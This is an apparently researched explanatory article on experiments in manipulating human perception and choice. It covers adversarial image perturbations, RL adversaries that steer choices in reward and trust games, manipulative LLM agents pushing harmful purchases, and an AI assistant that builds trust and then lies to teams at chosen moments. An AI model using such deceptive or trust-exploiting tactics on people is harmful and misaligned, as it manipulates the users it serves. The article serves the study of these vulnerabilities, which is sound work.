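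Being in an experiment did not make most people suspicious. Nobody asked participants directly whether the agent had ulterior motives, but some mentioned such motives in their comments. In the purchasing scenarios, 13.2% did so after talking to the manipulative agent and 28.9% after talking to the agent with the list of tactics. The two agents were about equally successful, so noticing something odd may not have helped much. However, participants commented after making their decisions, and some may have kept their suspicions to themselves.

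The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the study, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, who might have been easier to manipulate. The scenarios were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. At the end, the researchers told participants what the study was really about and which options had been best.

The main reason to doubt the size of the effect is that the stakes were pretend. Participants were choosing for an imaginary person and lost nothing by following a confident assistant. Even users of the neutral agent switched to a harmful purchase in more than a quarter of cases, so many of them probably had no strong opinion to begin with. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that participants' awareness of being in an experiment may have influenced their ratings, but don't say in which direction.

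### Did avoiding consent reveal larger effects?

The Zurich and Hong Kong results can go on a common scale called Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same rough labels apply to d, which the table gives for Facebook because its outcome was an average instead of a proportion.

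| Study | Consent | What changed | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kramer and colleagues | Only to Facebook's general terms | Emotional words in users' own posts | d = 0.02 at most |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | None | Deltas awarded | h = 0.28 to 0.55 |
| Sabour and colleagues | Yes, with the agents' aims hidden | Switches to a harmful option | h = 0.64 to 0.68 |

The effects were largest in the study with consent. Its effect on purchases would be only about 0.5 if calculated from the figures in its abstract, but that is still as large as the best result from Zurich. These three studies therefore don't support the idea that covert experiments would find people much more vulnerable than experiments with consent do.

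They don't refute it either, because they differ in almost everything, including consent. A ten-turn conversation gives an AI more opportunity to influence someone than a single comment does, and changing a rating in private is easier than admitting in public that a stranger has changed your mind. The effect might have been larger or smaller if Sabour and colleagues had been able to run their agents on unsuspecting shoppers spending real money.

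Both covert experiments ran without participants' consent, but neither searched for what would work best on people. Facebook tested two ways of filtering posts. The 689,003 users in its experiment would fill only about 17 groups large enough to detect an effect of 0.02, so comparing thousands of options with that precision would require far more people. The Zurich team collected 478 usable results in four months. At that rate, testing the 11,000 candidates in one full-length run of the image search by Reznik and colleagues would take more than seven years.

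## What happens when a model of human vision is searched instead of people?

Searching a neural network instead of people is far faster. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) describes a method that could alter a batch of 100 photographs within five minutes on one graphics processor, even though each photograph went through between 200 and 2,000 small adjustments. People saw only the finished images. However, images that fool the network may have no effect on a person.

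### How the search works

The researcher starts with a photograph X, such as a picture of a dog, and chooses a category that the altered image should resemble, such as "cat". In the version that Veerabadran and colleagues describe, a program looks for the altered image X′ with the highest value of

average over t of log P(cat | t(X′))

subject to |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here P(cat | …) is the surrogate model's probability for "cat", t is a random change in viewing conditions, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

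The surrogate is an ensemble, a group of networks whose scores for each category are averaged. Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks in their main experiments because an image that fools several networks is more likely to transfer to people.

Online participants have different screens and sit at different distances and angles, so at each step the program rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrinks it to as little as half its size and shifts it by up to a quarter of its width. It then looks for a perturbation that works on average across such changes.

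To improve the image, the program repeats one small update:

new value = old value + α × sign(gradient)

Here α is the step size, and the sign of the gradient gives the direction that makes "cat" more likely. The program cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, so if ε is 2, a value that starts at 100 stays between 98 and 102.

One gradient calculation shows how a small change to each pixel value would affect the model's output. An experimenter changing one value at a time would need at least 150,528 answers from people to get the same information for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, even if people always answered consistently and could report exact probabilities.

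### Sixty-three milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues introduced this approach to fooling people in 2018. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small increase could show up. The short exposure also gave the brain less time to use its feedback connections.

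The perturbations could change a pixel value by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. Elsayed and colleagues also put an artificial retina in front of the networks. It blurred the picture away from the centre, as the eye does, so that the search would not rely on details that participants couldn't see. They kept only images that fooled all ten surrogate networks.

Any perturbation this large might cause mistakes simply by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the photograph. It changed the answers of two other networks on at most about 1.5% of images.

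People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues later reanalysed the experiment and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Each person did one or more of three tasks (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage), which gave 91 comparisons. Accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in only 61 of them.

The flipped control doesn't rule out the possibility that the original perturbation covered the part of the picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Elsayed and colleagues ruled it out with a task that had no right answer. They took a picture of something else, such as an airplane, altered it towards "dog" by up to 40 levels, and made participants choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three tasks, participants chose the category the attack targeted more often than chance. Damage to a picture of an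 airplane wouldn't favour one animal over the other in this way.

A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference objected that the results depended on the strong assumption that viewers had little time. Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task with 50 online participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. Some effect therefore remained without a time limit, but the task had a right answer, so the perturbation could have caused the extra errors by covering up details in the images.

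### No time limit and much smaller changes

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from their main experiments and reduced the largest change to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments, which differed in how the researchers made the two versions.

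In one experiment, participants compared two versions of a picture of, say, a cat, one that the attack had made more cat-like and one that it had made less so. The question was natural, but the attack might have worked just by sharpening one picture and blurring the other. Another experiment paired an attacked image with one that carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. This kept the two perturbations equal in size, but participants might have picked whichever image looked more distorted. A separate test found that the attacked images did look more distorted, though this didn't explain people's choices.

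The third experiment gives the best evidence that the perturbations carried information about particular categories. The researchers altered one copy of a photograph towards one category, such as "cat", and another copy towards a second, such as "truck". They asked about cats in some blocks of questions and about trucks in others. People's preference between the same two images changed with the question, which a general preference for sharper or less distorted pictures can't explain. However, neither picture showed a cat or a truck, so the question was odd and people may have interpreted it differently.

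All three experiments found an effect at every size of allowed change, and the effect grew with the size. It didn't come from a handful of unusual images. In the third experiment, the researchers found no good evidence that the effects of individual images departed from a bell curve.

That average probably understates the effect of the best images. In a talk called *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, showed the audience two images with changes of up to 2 levels and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more people raised their hands for the attacked image, a split of roughly 60 to 40. This is only weak evidence, because he may have chosen an unusually good example and people in an audience can copy one another.

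### A comparison with equal access

At the smallest size, people chose the attack's image on 52% of trials in the third experiment, and a network that played no part in designing the images chose it on 85.3%. The search didn't test images on either people or that network, so a shortage of human trials can't by itself explain the gap.

Even with equal access, the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the test network resembled the surrogates much more than a human brain does. It was another artificial image classifier, probably with similar training, whereas people have feedback connections, two eyes and years of experience with moving objects. The 33-point gap therefore reflects both how easy each system is to fool and how well the surrogates approximate it.

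Limits on human trials still matter indirectly. An experimenter with unlimited trials could run the search on people, or use their answers to build a better model of human vision. When trials are limited, the experimenter depends on how closely existing networks already resemble people.

Other results from the same study suggest that the resemblance is weak. In the third experiment, an image's effect on people had a correlation of only 0.18 with its effect on a network that wasn't used to design the image. Ranking images by how well they fool such a network is therefore a poor way to predict which will work best on people.

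The type of surrogate also mattered. The researchers made one set of images with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, and another with attention-based networks, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture. When 396 people compared the two sets at a limit of 16 levels, they reliably judged the attention-based images to be closer to the target category. The perturbations in those images also followed the edges of objects more closely. But when people compared each set with images altered towards a different category, they chose the convolutional images 51.5% of the time and the attention-based images 52.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

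### Networks that resist small changes

Changing how the surrogate is trained makes a far bigger difference. In adversarial training, engineers repeatedly attack a network during training and teach it to give the correct label anyway. Many faint patterns that would fool an ordinary network don't fool the resulting one, so an attacker has to make changes that look more meaningful, and these may also affect people.

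Gaziv and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network. They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They also used simple pictures of circles and triangles to estimate and correct for each participant's lapses.

Some perturbations were designed only to move people's answers away from the original category. Those made using an ordinary surrogate model had very little effect, but when the surrogate was adversarially trained, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category, under the same size limit (an L2 norm of 30).

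That figure alone could mean that the images had become unrecognisable, because someone guessing among nine options would also miss the original category 89% of the time. But when Gaziv and colleagues aimed for a particular category, participants chose it about 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance, so they were seeing something specific. Perturbations from the ordinary network had no such effect, and neither did blending the photograph with a real one from the target category within the same size limit.

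The method also worked on photographs unlike those used in training. The chosen category received 55% of answers when the starting pictures came from the internet and social media. It received 70% when the pictures began as random noise, although many of those looked unconvincing for some categories.

An experimenter who had tried only the ordinary network would have concluded that people's answers were stable under changes of this size. The people, the task and the size limit were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the surrogate. If the altered images still count as pictures of their original subjects, this is the clearest example of a weak search making people look more robust than they are.

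A surrogate network trained to resist changes with an L2 norm of 3 shifted people's answers more efficiently than networks trained at 1 or 10, so more adversarial training was not always better. Networks trained with a limit on the largest change to any pixel were much less effective at inducing a chosen category than those trained with a limit on the L2 norm.

### Putting the sizes on one scale

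Gaziv and colleagues measured pixel values from 0 to 1, while the other two studies measured them in levels up to 255. A picture in their study had 150,528 values, so an L2 norm of 30 corresponds to a root-mean-square change, a kind of average, of

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 levels out of 255. For the other studies, the largest allowed change is also an upper limit on this average.

| Attack | Average change per pixel value | Effect on people |
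| --- | --- | --- |
| Elsayed and colleagues | At most 32 levels | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest size | At most 2 levels | Attack's image chosen on 52% of trials |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary surrogate | At most about 20 levels | Very little |
| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained surrogate | At most about 20 levels | About 90% of answers changed, and about 60% matched a chosen category |

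Some values can change by more than the average, because an L2 limit lets the program concentrate most of the change in the parts of the picture that matter most. If the whole change were confined to a quarter of the values, each would shift by about 39 levels, which is more than Elsayed and colleagues allowed for any value.

Only the comparison between the two surrogates within the study by Gaziv and colleagues isolates the benefit of a better surrogate. The jump from 52% to 90% in the table doesn't, because the perturbations were about ten times larger, the viewing times differed, and the two percentages measure different things.

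Smaller changes also had some effect. Gaziv and colleagues report that, with their best surrogate, an L2 norm of only about 9, or 6 levels on average, was enough for the target category to exceed 10% of answers. The smallest perturbations in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues were much weaker, because their limit of 2 levels allows an L2 norm of at most about 3 for a picture of this size.

### How much tougher are people than a robust network?

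In the same study, Gaziv and colleagues also tested their images on a second adversarially trained network with the same design as the surrogate but a different random starting point. Again, the search had queried neither this network nor the participants. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as this network did to show the same amount of disruption.

A factor of two is small compared with the gap between people and ordinary networks. Some of it may also come from the surrogate, which was much more similar to the test network than to people. But adversarially trained networks are unusually hard to fool, so the result doesn't mean people are nearly as easy to fool as an ordinary image classifier.

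Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates of how often such perturbations exist as lower bounds, because the surrogate is an imperfect model of human vision and may miss some that would work. A search using a better model might find smaller perturbations that work. The images also had to work on a pool of people, so the researchers did not search for changes that would affect only one person.

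### Did the attack fool people or change the picture?

Critics can argue that the strongest attacks changed what the pictures truly show, in which case participants who gave the new category were right.

Elsayed and colleagues judged a picture's category by the label people would give it with unlimited time. By that standard, most of the pictures in their study and in Veerabadran and colleagues' study kept their original category.

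The images made by Gaziv and colleagues are harder to defend by that standard. Their effects were much the same whether people saw them for 100 or 800 milliseconds, so there is no sign that a slightly longer look corrects the answer. If people with unlimited time would also say "cat", the images have changed category under the rule Elsayed and colleagues used.

Another possible standard is what stood in front of the camera. *L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar methods to help people learn to recognise categories, suggests describing the features added by disruptive perturbations as "hallucinations" of objects that were never there. By this standard, a participant who answers "cat" is wrong, because there was no cat. But if someone painted a cat over the whole photograph, nobody would call seeing it a visual error. The standard therefore makes sense only with a limit on how much the picture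 may change.

Gaziv and colleagues chose their limit with this in mind. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, random changes begin to affect recognition at an L2 norm of about 30, while the median distance between two natural photographs is about 132. The altered images were therefore much closer to their originals than another photograph typically would be.

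Those distances are inconclusive, because a convincing picture of a cat may be close even if a typical photograph of a cat is far away. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the general argument. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest one that truly belongs to another category. A classifier that never changes its answer within a distance larger than ε* will miss some real changes of category. Random perturbations reveal little about ε*, because they almost never point toward the nearest picture in another category.

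Measuring ε* requires true labels, and for photographs these usually come from people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The best earlier networks had resisted just over 70% of attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues beat that record but predicted that larger networks would level off at about 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people would also level off near 90%. They attributed this limit to attacks that produced images that no longer matched their original labels.

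That explanation is plausible, but applying it to every picture would make people right by definition. Researchers need other evidence of what a picture shows, such as a record of how it was made or the judgment of people who can compare it with the original.

The 60% success rate probably also combines results from different kinds of image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people often seemed to agree with a network's labels for 48 apparently meaningless images. A few, including one of a chain-link fence, did show what the network had labelled them as. For 21 of the 48, people agreed with the network no more often than chance. Similarly, some of the images made by Gaziv and colleagues may clearly show the new category, while others are only briefly mistaken for it.

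A cheap experiment could separate these cases by showing participants the finished images without a time limit and asking both what each picture looks like and what they think the camera recorded. Someone who answers "a cat" and then "a dog with something added" has not been fooled in any ordinary sense. Images that still lead people to answer the second question incorrectly would be much better candidates for human adversarial examples.

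For now, the evidence is weakest for the most important case, a change that moves most people's answers without changing the picture's category. Changes of 2 levels almost certainly leave the category intact, but they shift choices by only about two percentage points. Most answers can move when the changes average up to 20 levels, but many of those pictures may have changed category. Even if the critics are right about this, much smaller alterations to ordinary photographs change people's answers than experiments with ordinary surrogates had suggested.

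### Where the new surrogates fail

Adversarially trained networks are better surrogates than ordinary ones, but they still differ from people in many ways. Reznik and colleagues tested this by looking for pictures on which two such networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Participants then chose between those two labels.

On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks matched individual participants' answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's answer between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks were close to chance even when all ten people who saw an image agreed.

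The design makes these results look slightly more dramatic than they are. Since the two networks always disagreed, every human answer had to match exactly one of them, so the four networks' scores had to average 50%. The experiment could still have revealed a good model of human vision, because when one network correctly predicted people's preferences in a simulation, it scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. None of the real networks stood out this way.

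A fairer comparison uses networks that the search did not target. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks on the same pictures. On average, these networks matched a participant's answer 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search had direct access to neither these networks nor the people, so such access can't explain the 14-point difference. The difference could partly reflect weaknesses that the 17 networks share with the four the search targeted.

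These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. An attack works if it changes which category people choose, even if the surrogate's boundary between the categories differs from theirs. Reznik and colleagues also generated whole pictures instead of making limited changes to photographs, so they tested the networks on images that adversarial training doesn't directly cover. And their four networks had been trained to resist attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, a kind of training that Gaziv and colleagues found less useful for influencing people.

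Differences between the model and human vision create two problems for someone who wants to fool people. Part of the search will exploit the model's quirks, producing images that fool the model but not people. The search will also miss weaknesses that people have and the model lacks. Using several models helps with the first problem, but it can't reveal a human weakness that none of them has.

Reznik and colleagues discuss the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's earlier suggestion that each person may have their own adversarial weaknesses, which could remain hidden because targeting one observer directly is so difficult. High agreement between participants doesn't rule this out, since nobody designed the pictures to draw different responses from different people.

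Reznik and colleagues found no reliable link among the 17 networks between resistance to standard attacks and agreement with people, so the most robust network isn't necessarily the best surrogate.

### Using people's answers to improve the surrogate

Researchers can also use human trials to train the surrogate. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 ambiguous images of handwritten digits and collected 200,000 answers from 400 people. After excluding 154 people who did poorly on check trials, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. At the online rate used earlier, all 200,000 answers would cost about $4,800 before fees.

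Training on the pooled answers made the networks about 20 percentage points better at predicting people's answers. Further training on each participant's own answers added about 5 points for that person and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 participants. Most of what the networks learned was therefore common to many people, but individuals also had some predictable habits.

Wei and colleagues then tried to exploit those habits. They brought 18 people into a laboratory, collected about 500 answers from each and trained a separate model for every person. They used pairs of these models to generate digits that one person should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. Each participant judged about 360 of these images.

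The success rate (the share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits) rose by only about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among the images that did split a pair, the share where each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12 points. Personal models therefore helped more with predicting who would see which digit than with creating disagreement.

These digits were deliberately ambiguous, so neither person was wrong. The experiment shows that a search can target individual differences using a few hundred answers from each person, but it doesn't show that the same method could make someone misread a clear picture.

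Brain recordings may offer another way to choose surrogates. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of people looking at photographs to build models of brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Small targeted perturbations revealed brain-like response patterns in models based on adversarially trained networks, but not in those based on ordinary ones. This fits the behavioural results from Gaziv and colleagues. However, the comparison relied on existing scans, and it was still unknown how such perturbations affect the brain regions themselves.

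## Can people's choices be steered by an adversary trained on a model of them?

Researchers can also train surrogates on people's behaviour and use them to attack decisions instead of perception. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used such surrogates to steer people's choices in three simple games. In principle, they could have trained their adversary by letting it play against people, but they considered this unfeasible because the training needs a very large number of responses and people take time to respond.

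### From ordinary play to an attack

Dezfouli and colleagues began with records of people playing each game without an adversary. They fitted a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict each person's next action. They called this network the learner model.

They then froze the learner model and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In two of the games, the adversary received the learner model's summary of play so far and chose what would happen next, such as whether an action would earn a reward. It scored points when the learner model did what the researchers wanted.

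Finally, new participants faced the trained adversary. The learner model no longer made choices, but it kept updating its summary from each participant's actions, so the adversary could respond to that person.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

In the first game, participants chose between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, they saw a smiling face if it had earned a cent and a sad face if it had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game.

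Dezfouli and colleagues based their learner model on 484 people's choices from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. When 157 new participants played against the adversary, they chose the target on 70% of trials on average, while the learner model chose it on 76.4% in simulation. The researchers compared the 70% with the 50% expected from equal rewards, not with a group whose rewards came at random.

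In simulated games, the adversary placed the target's rewards on trials when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. A typical game opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, the adversary spaced out the rewards to save some for later. One simulated player tended to try the other square once and then go back to the target. The adversary put the other square's rewards on the trials just after those visits, when the player had already left.

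These tactics depended on an accurate model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple program that keeps a running estimate of how much each option is worth. That adversary won 73.4% of choices from Q-learning but only 58.1% from the learner model based on people. An experimenter who relied on the wrong model would have missed about two-thirds of the effect, at least in simulation.

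### Rare trials near the end

The second game, a go/no-go task, had 350 trials. Participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and did nothing when they saw a rare "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and no-go shapes always made up 10% of the total.

This adversary worked from a learner model based on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, and it didn't react to individual participants. The 139 people who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 for random order. That is 23% more, but only about two extra errors per person.

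The adversary placed more of the no-go shapes late in the task, when people in the original data had been more likely to press by mistake. This rise in mistakes resembles the vigilance decrement. Putting all 35 no-go shapes at the end would probably have backfired, because participants would have had to stay alert for only a short time.

The true effect may be larger than 2.2 errors, because Dezfouli and colleagues analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors, both with and without the adversary. This could have excluded people whom the attack pushed to 32 errors or more.

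### Building trust and then exploiting it

In the third game, participants received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decided how much to invest with a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum.

An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid a lot at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage a larger investment. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts.

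Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' earnings equal. If a participant invested 10 of their 20 units, the partner received 30 and could return 10, leaving each player with 20. When tested on 155 people, this adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) later studied a similar attack on teams. In each of 25 teams, three students and an AI assistant answered trivia questions for 25 rounds. After seeing all the answers, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to correct answers.

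For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. After that, it could lie, and it lied by backing the team's most accurate member when that person was wrong. To decide when to lie, it used a model of how trust changes. One version treated trust as a random quantity with the average

(1 + wₛnₛ) / (2 + wₛnₛ + w_f n_f)

Here nₛ and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and the weights wₛ and w_f describe how strongly people react to each. If both weights are 1, average trust in an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones is 9/12, or 0.75. Another right answer raises it to 0.77, while a lie lowers it to 0.69, so the assistant has to save its lies for the rounds in which they do the most damage.

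The other version used a small neural network fitted to earlier teams' behaviour. Both versions harmed the teams, and the neural network was more dangerous. Students gave the assistant's answers fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, so the attack gradually weakened the trust it depended on. Musaffar and colleagues compared scores before and after the attack began, so the effect of misplaced trust is hard to separate from the effect of losing an assistant that had usually been right.

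### What the same search would cost on people

The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues built needed little human data by the standards of machine learning.

| Game | Human decisions behind the learner model | Human decisions in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two squares | About 48,400 | 15,700 |
| Go/no-go | 269,500 | 48,650 |
| Trust game | 2,320 | 2,090 (highest earnings) and 1,550 (equal earnings) |

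Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and received $0.40 each, plus one cent for each smiling face in the first game or each unit of money in the trust game. Someone who found 25 smiling faces would have earned 65 cents. At that rate, paying all 157 participants would have cost about $102 before fees.

Training the adversary for that game took up to 900,000 iterations against the learner model. Each iteration updates the adversary and does not necessarily correspond to one choice by a player. If each iteration did require a new human choice, a full run would need 9,000 people and cost about $5,850, which a well-funded laboratory could pay.

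However, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings. Running all of them for 900,000 iterations with human players would take 162,000 people and about $105,000. The researchers also tested each combination at nine points during training, with 2,000 simulated games each time. Replacing those 324,000 games with human ones would cost another $211,000. Training and testing would need 486,000 participants in total, more than twice the size of Prolific's active panel.

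Pay would probably be higher today. Mechanical Turk has closed, and Prolific requires at least $8 an hour. At that rate, the $0.40 paid for the go/no-go task would cover only three minutes, or about half a second per trial.

### A hand-written rule that did as well

An academic competition tested other ways of steering people in the two-square game. Researchers submitted rules for placing the rewards, again with 25 on each side, and the organisers tried them on 3,521 people. The number of trials and the pay were the same as in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues.

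The winning entry used no trained model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, who describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), based it on the idea that people like regularity. The target side first gave a reward on every second click, then on every third, fourth and fifth, then more often again. If the participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped until they settled on the target side again. The entry placed the other side's rewards where participants following the pattern would miss them, or left them until the end.

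People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the trained adversary's 70%. Nobody compared the two methods on the same group of people, so one may be slightly better. But the similar results suggest that hundreds of thousands of training iterations gave little or no advantage over one good guess about human psychology.

One possible explanation is that about 70% is close to the most anyone can achieve under these rules. Another is that both attacks stopped well short of the limit. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own rule, calling its effect a lower bound because they made several design decisions arbitrarily.

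The competition was also a small direct search on people, because the organisers assigned more participants to the better-performing rules as results came in. The whole contest used about 352,000 human choices and would have cost roughly $2,400 in pay. It was affordable because people had already narrowed the possibilities to a few promising rules. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place 25 rewards on each of two squares over 100 trials, and rules that react to the player add more.

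The steering cost participants very little. Under the winning rule, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, a difference worth 3.4 cents. People might have explored more if they had been losing more money.

### Where the model has to guess

A learner model is most reliable in situations like those in its training data. But an adversary is trained to find whatever sequence works best on the model, which may be one that no person in the original data saw. The model's prediction for such a sequence could be badly wrong. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

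As with image surrogates, the search may exploit the model's errors or miss weaknesses that only people have.

Either problem could help explain why the attack's success rate fell from 76.4% on the learner model to 70% on people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the people they tested differed from those in the training data. To reduce extrapolation error, the researchers used small networks with no more than ten units in the recurrent layer.

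When an attack falls short, they propose testing it on people, adding the new data to the old and refitting the model. They conjecture that repeating this will often lead to the desired behaviour. In the two-square game, ten rounds with 157 new participants each would need 1,570 people and cost about $1,020 at the original pay. This is far cheaper than training directly on people, though each round adds a delay.

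*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of refitting for a benign purpose. A program divided a shared pool of money among four players, who each decided how much to return. Returned money grew by 40%, so the pool could last if players returned enough. The program was designed to maximise the total that players kept.

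The first set of simulated players learned from 537 games, including 234 played with an early version of the program. They predicted people's behaviour well, even under a hand-written rule absent from their training data, so extrapolation doesn't always fail.

Koster and colleagues then added 453 games involving 1,812 people, trained new simulated players on all 990 games, and used those players to train a new program. Participants earned around £15 an hour for 15 to 35 minutes, so their pay for the added games would have totalled between about £6,800 and £15,900.

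The original program roughly matched the hand-written rule. The new one beat the rule on total earnings but divided them less equally. Better data may have been the reason, but the new version also used larger networks, and its test had twice as many groups, which made a small difference easier to detect.

Refitting has to keep up with people as they learn. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review, warns that if people and a program adapt to each other at similar speeds, the program will always be suited to how people used to behave. In the study by Koster and colleagues, players earned more under the new program as they gained experience over three games. This is weak evidence about attacks, because people have much more reason to resist a program that exploits them than one that helps them.

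### Who can be steered

The averages in these experiments hide large differences between people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined these differences in the two-square and go/no-go games. It replaced the learner model with a four-unit network, small enough to interpret.

Their method looks for fixed points. If the network receives the same event repeatedly, such as choosing the left square and getting nothing, its preference between the squares changes each time and may settle at a steady value. For one such unrewarded choice, the steady value was about 56 to 44 in favour of one square in ordinary play, and about 75 to 25 in favour of the other under the adversary.

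In a second version of the paper, George and colleagues report that the fixed points for rewarded choices showed no reliable change. The adversary therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing how people responded to going unrewarded. This fits the simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, in which the adversary made the target's rewards rarer once a player had settled on it. The competition's winning rule likewise kept people clicking through increasingly long gaps between rewards.

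George and colleagues classed 36% of participants as resistant. If the same share of the 157 people Dezfouli and colleagues tested had chosen the target half the time, the other 64% would have had to choose it about 81% of the time to produce an average of 70%.

A person's fixed point at baseline predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose using this to identify vulnerable users before manipulation begins. They also suggest auditing a service by fitting a small network to each user's behaviour and flagging unusual changes in the fixed point. An attacker with the same records could use them to choose victims.

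The correlation between baseline and susceptibility may be less informative than it looks. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, the baseline appears on both sides of the comparison. Even if baseline and final behaviour were unrelated, equal spread in the two would then produce a correlation of −0.71 and a slope of −1. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86. A fairer test would be to predict people's final behaviour, or to estimate their baseline from one session and the change from other sessions.

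### From choosing to seeing

A much larger share of the effect carried over from the model to people in the two-square game than in the experiments with faint image perturbations. In the game, the adversary moved the learner model 26.4 percentage points from an even split and people 20 points, about three-quarters as far. Image perturbations of up to 2 levels moved a network 35.3 points and people 2 points.

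The learner model had the advantage of training on people playing the same game, and it had far less to learn than a surrogate for human vision would. On each trial, the adversary had only four possible settings, because each of the two squares either gave a reward or didn't, whereas an image attack can adjust every pixel value. A similar number of human answers might therefore be far too few to build an equally good surrogate for vision.

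The mistakes in these results also differ from those caused by adversarial examples, which need a correct answer that doesn't depend on the participant. The two-square game has no such answer on most trials. Someone who has found more rewards on the left can reasonably keep choosing left, even though the adversary has hidden the rewards on the right. In the trust game, investing with a partner who has always repaid is likewise a sensible risk.

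The go/no-go task does have correct answers, and the adversary made people give more wrong ones. But an orange circle and a blue triangle are easy to tell apart, so participants most likely pressed the space bar out of habit or inattention, not because they mistook one shape for the other.

Rewards can change what people report about a picture without changing how well they see it. *Longitudinal changes in reinforcement learning during smoking cessation* used a task in which a simple drawing of a face appeared for a tenth of a second, with a mouth either 11.5 or 13 mm long. Participants said whether the mouth was short or long, and correct answers for one length earned rewards three times as often as those for the other. This kind of schedule leads people to favour the answer that is rewarded more often, a tendency researchers measure separately from people's ability to tell the two mouths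 apart.

An adversary that controlled the rewards could probably make people mislabel more of these faces. To show that it had changed what people saw, an experimenter would have to find that they had become worse at telling the mouths apart, or that an error remained once both answers earned the same reward.

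## What has been found where the limits are looser?

A company can test on its own users almost for free, and a well-funded laboratory can pay tens of thousands of volunteers. Neuroscientists can record from a monkey's brain for hours a day. Such work gives a rough idea of how much an effect grows when researchers search harder for it, though none of it measures human perceptual errors directly.

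### Tests on a company's own users

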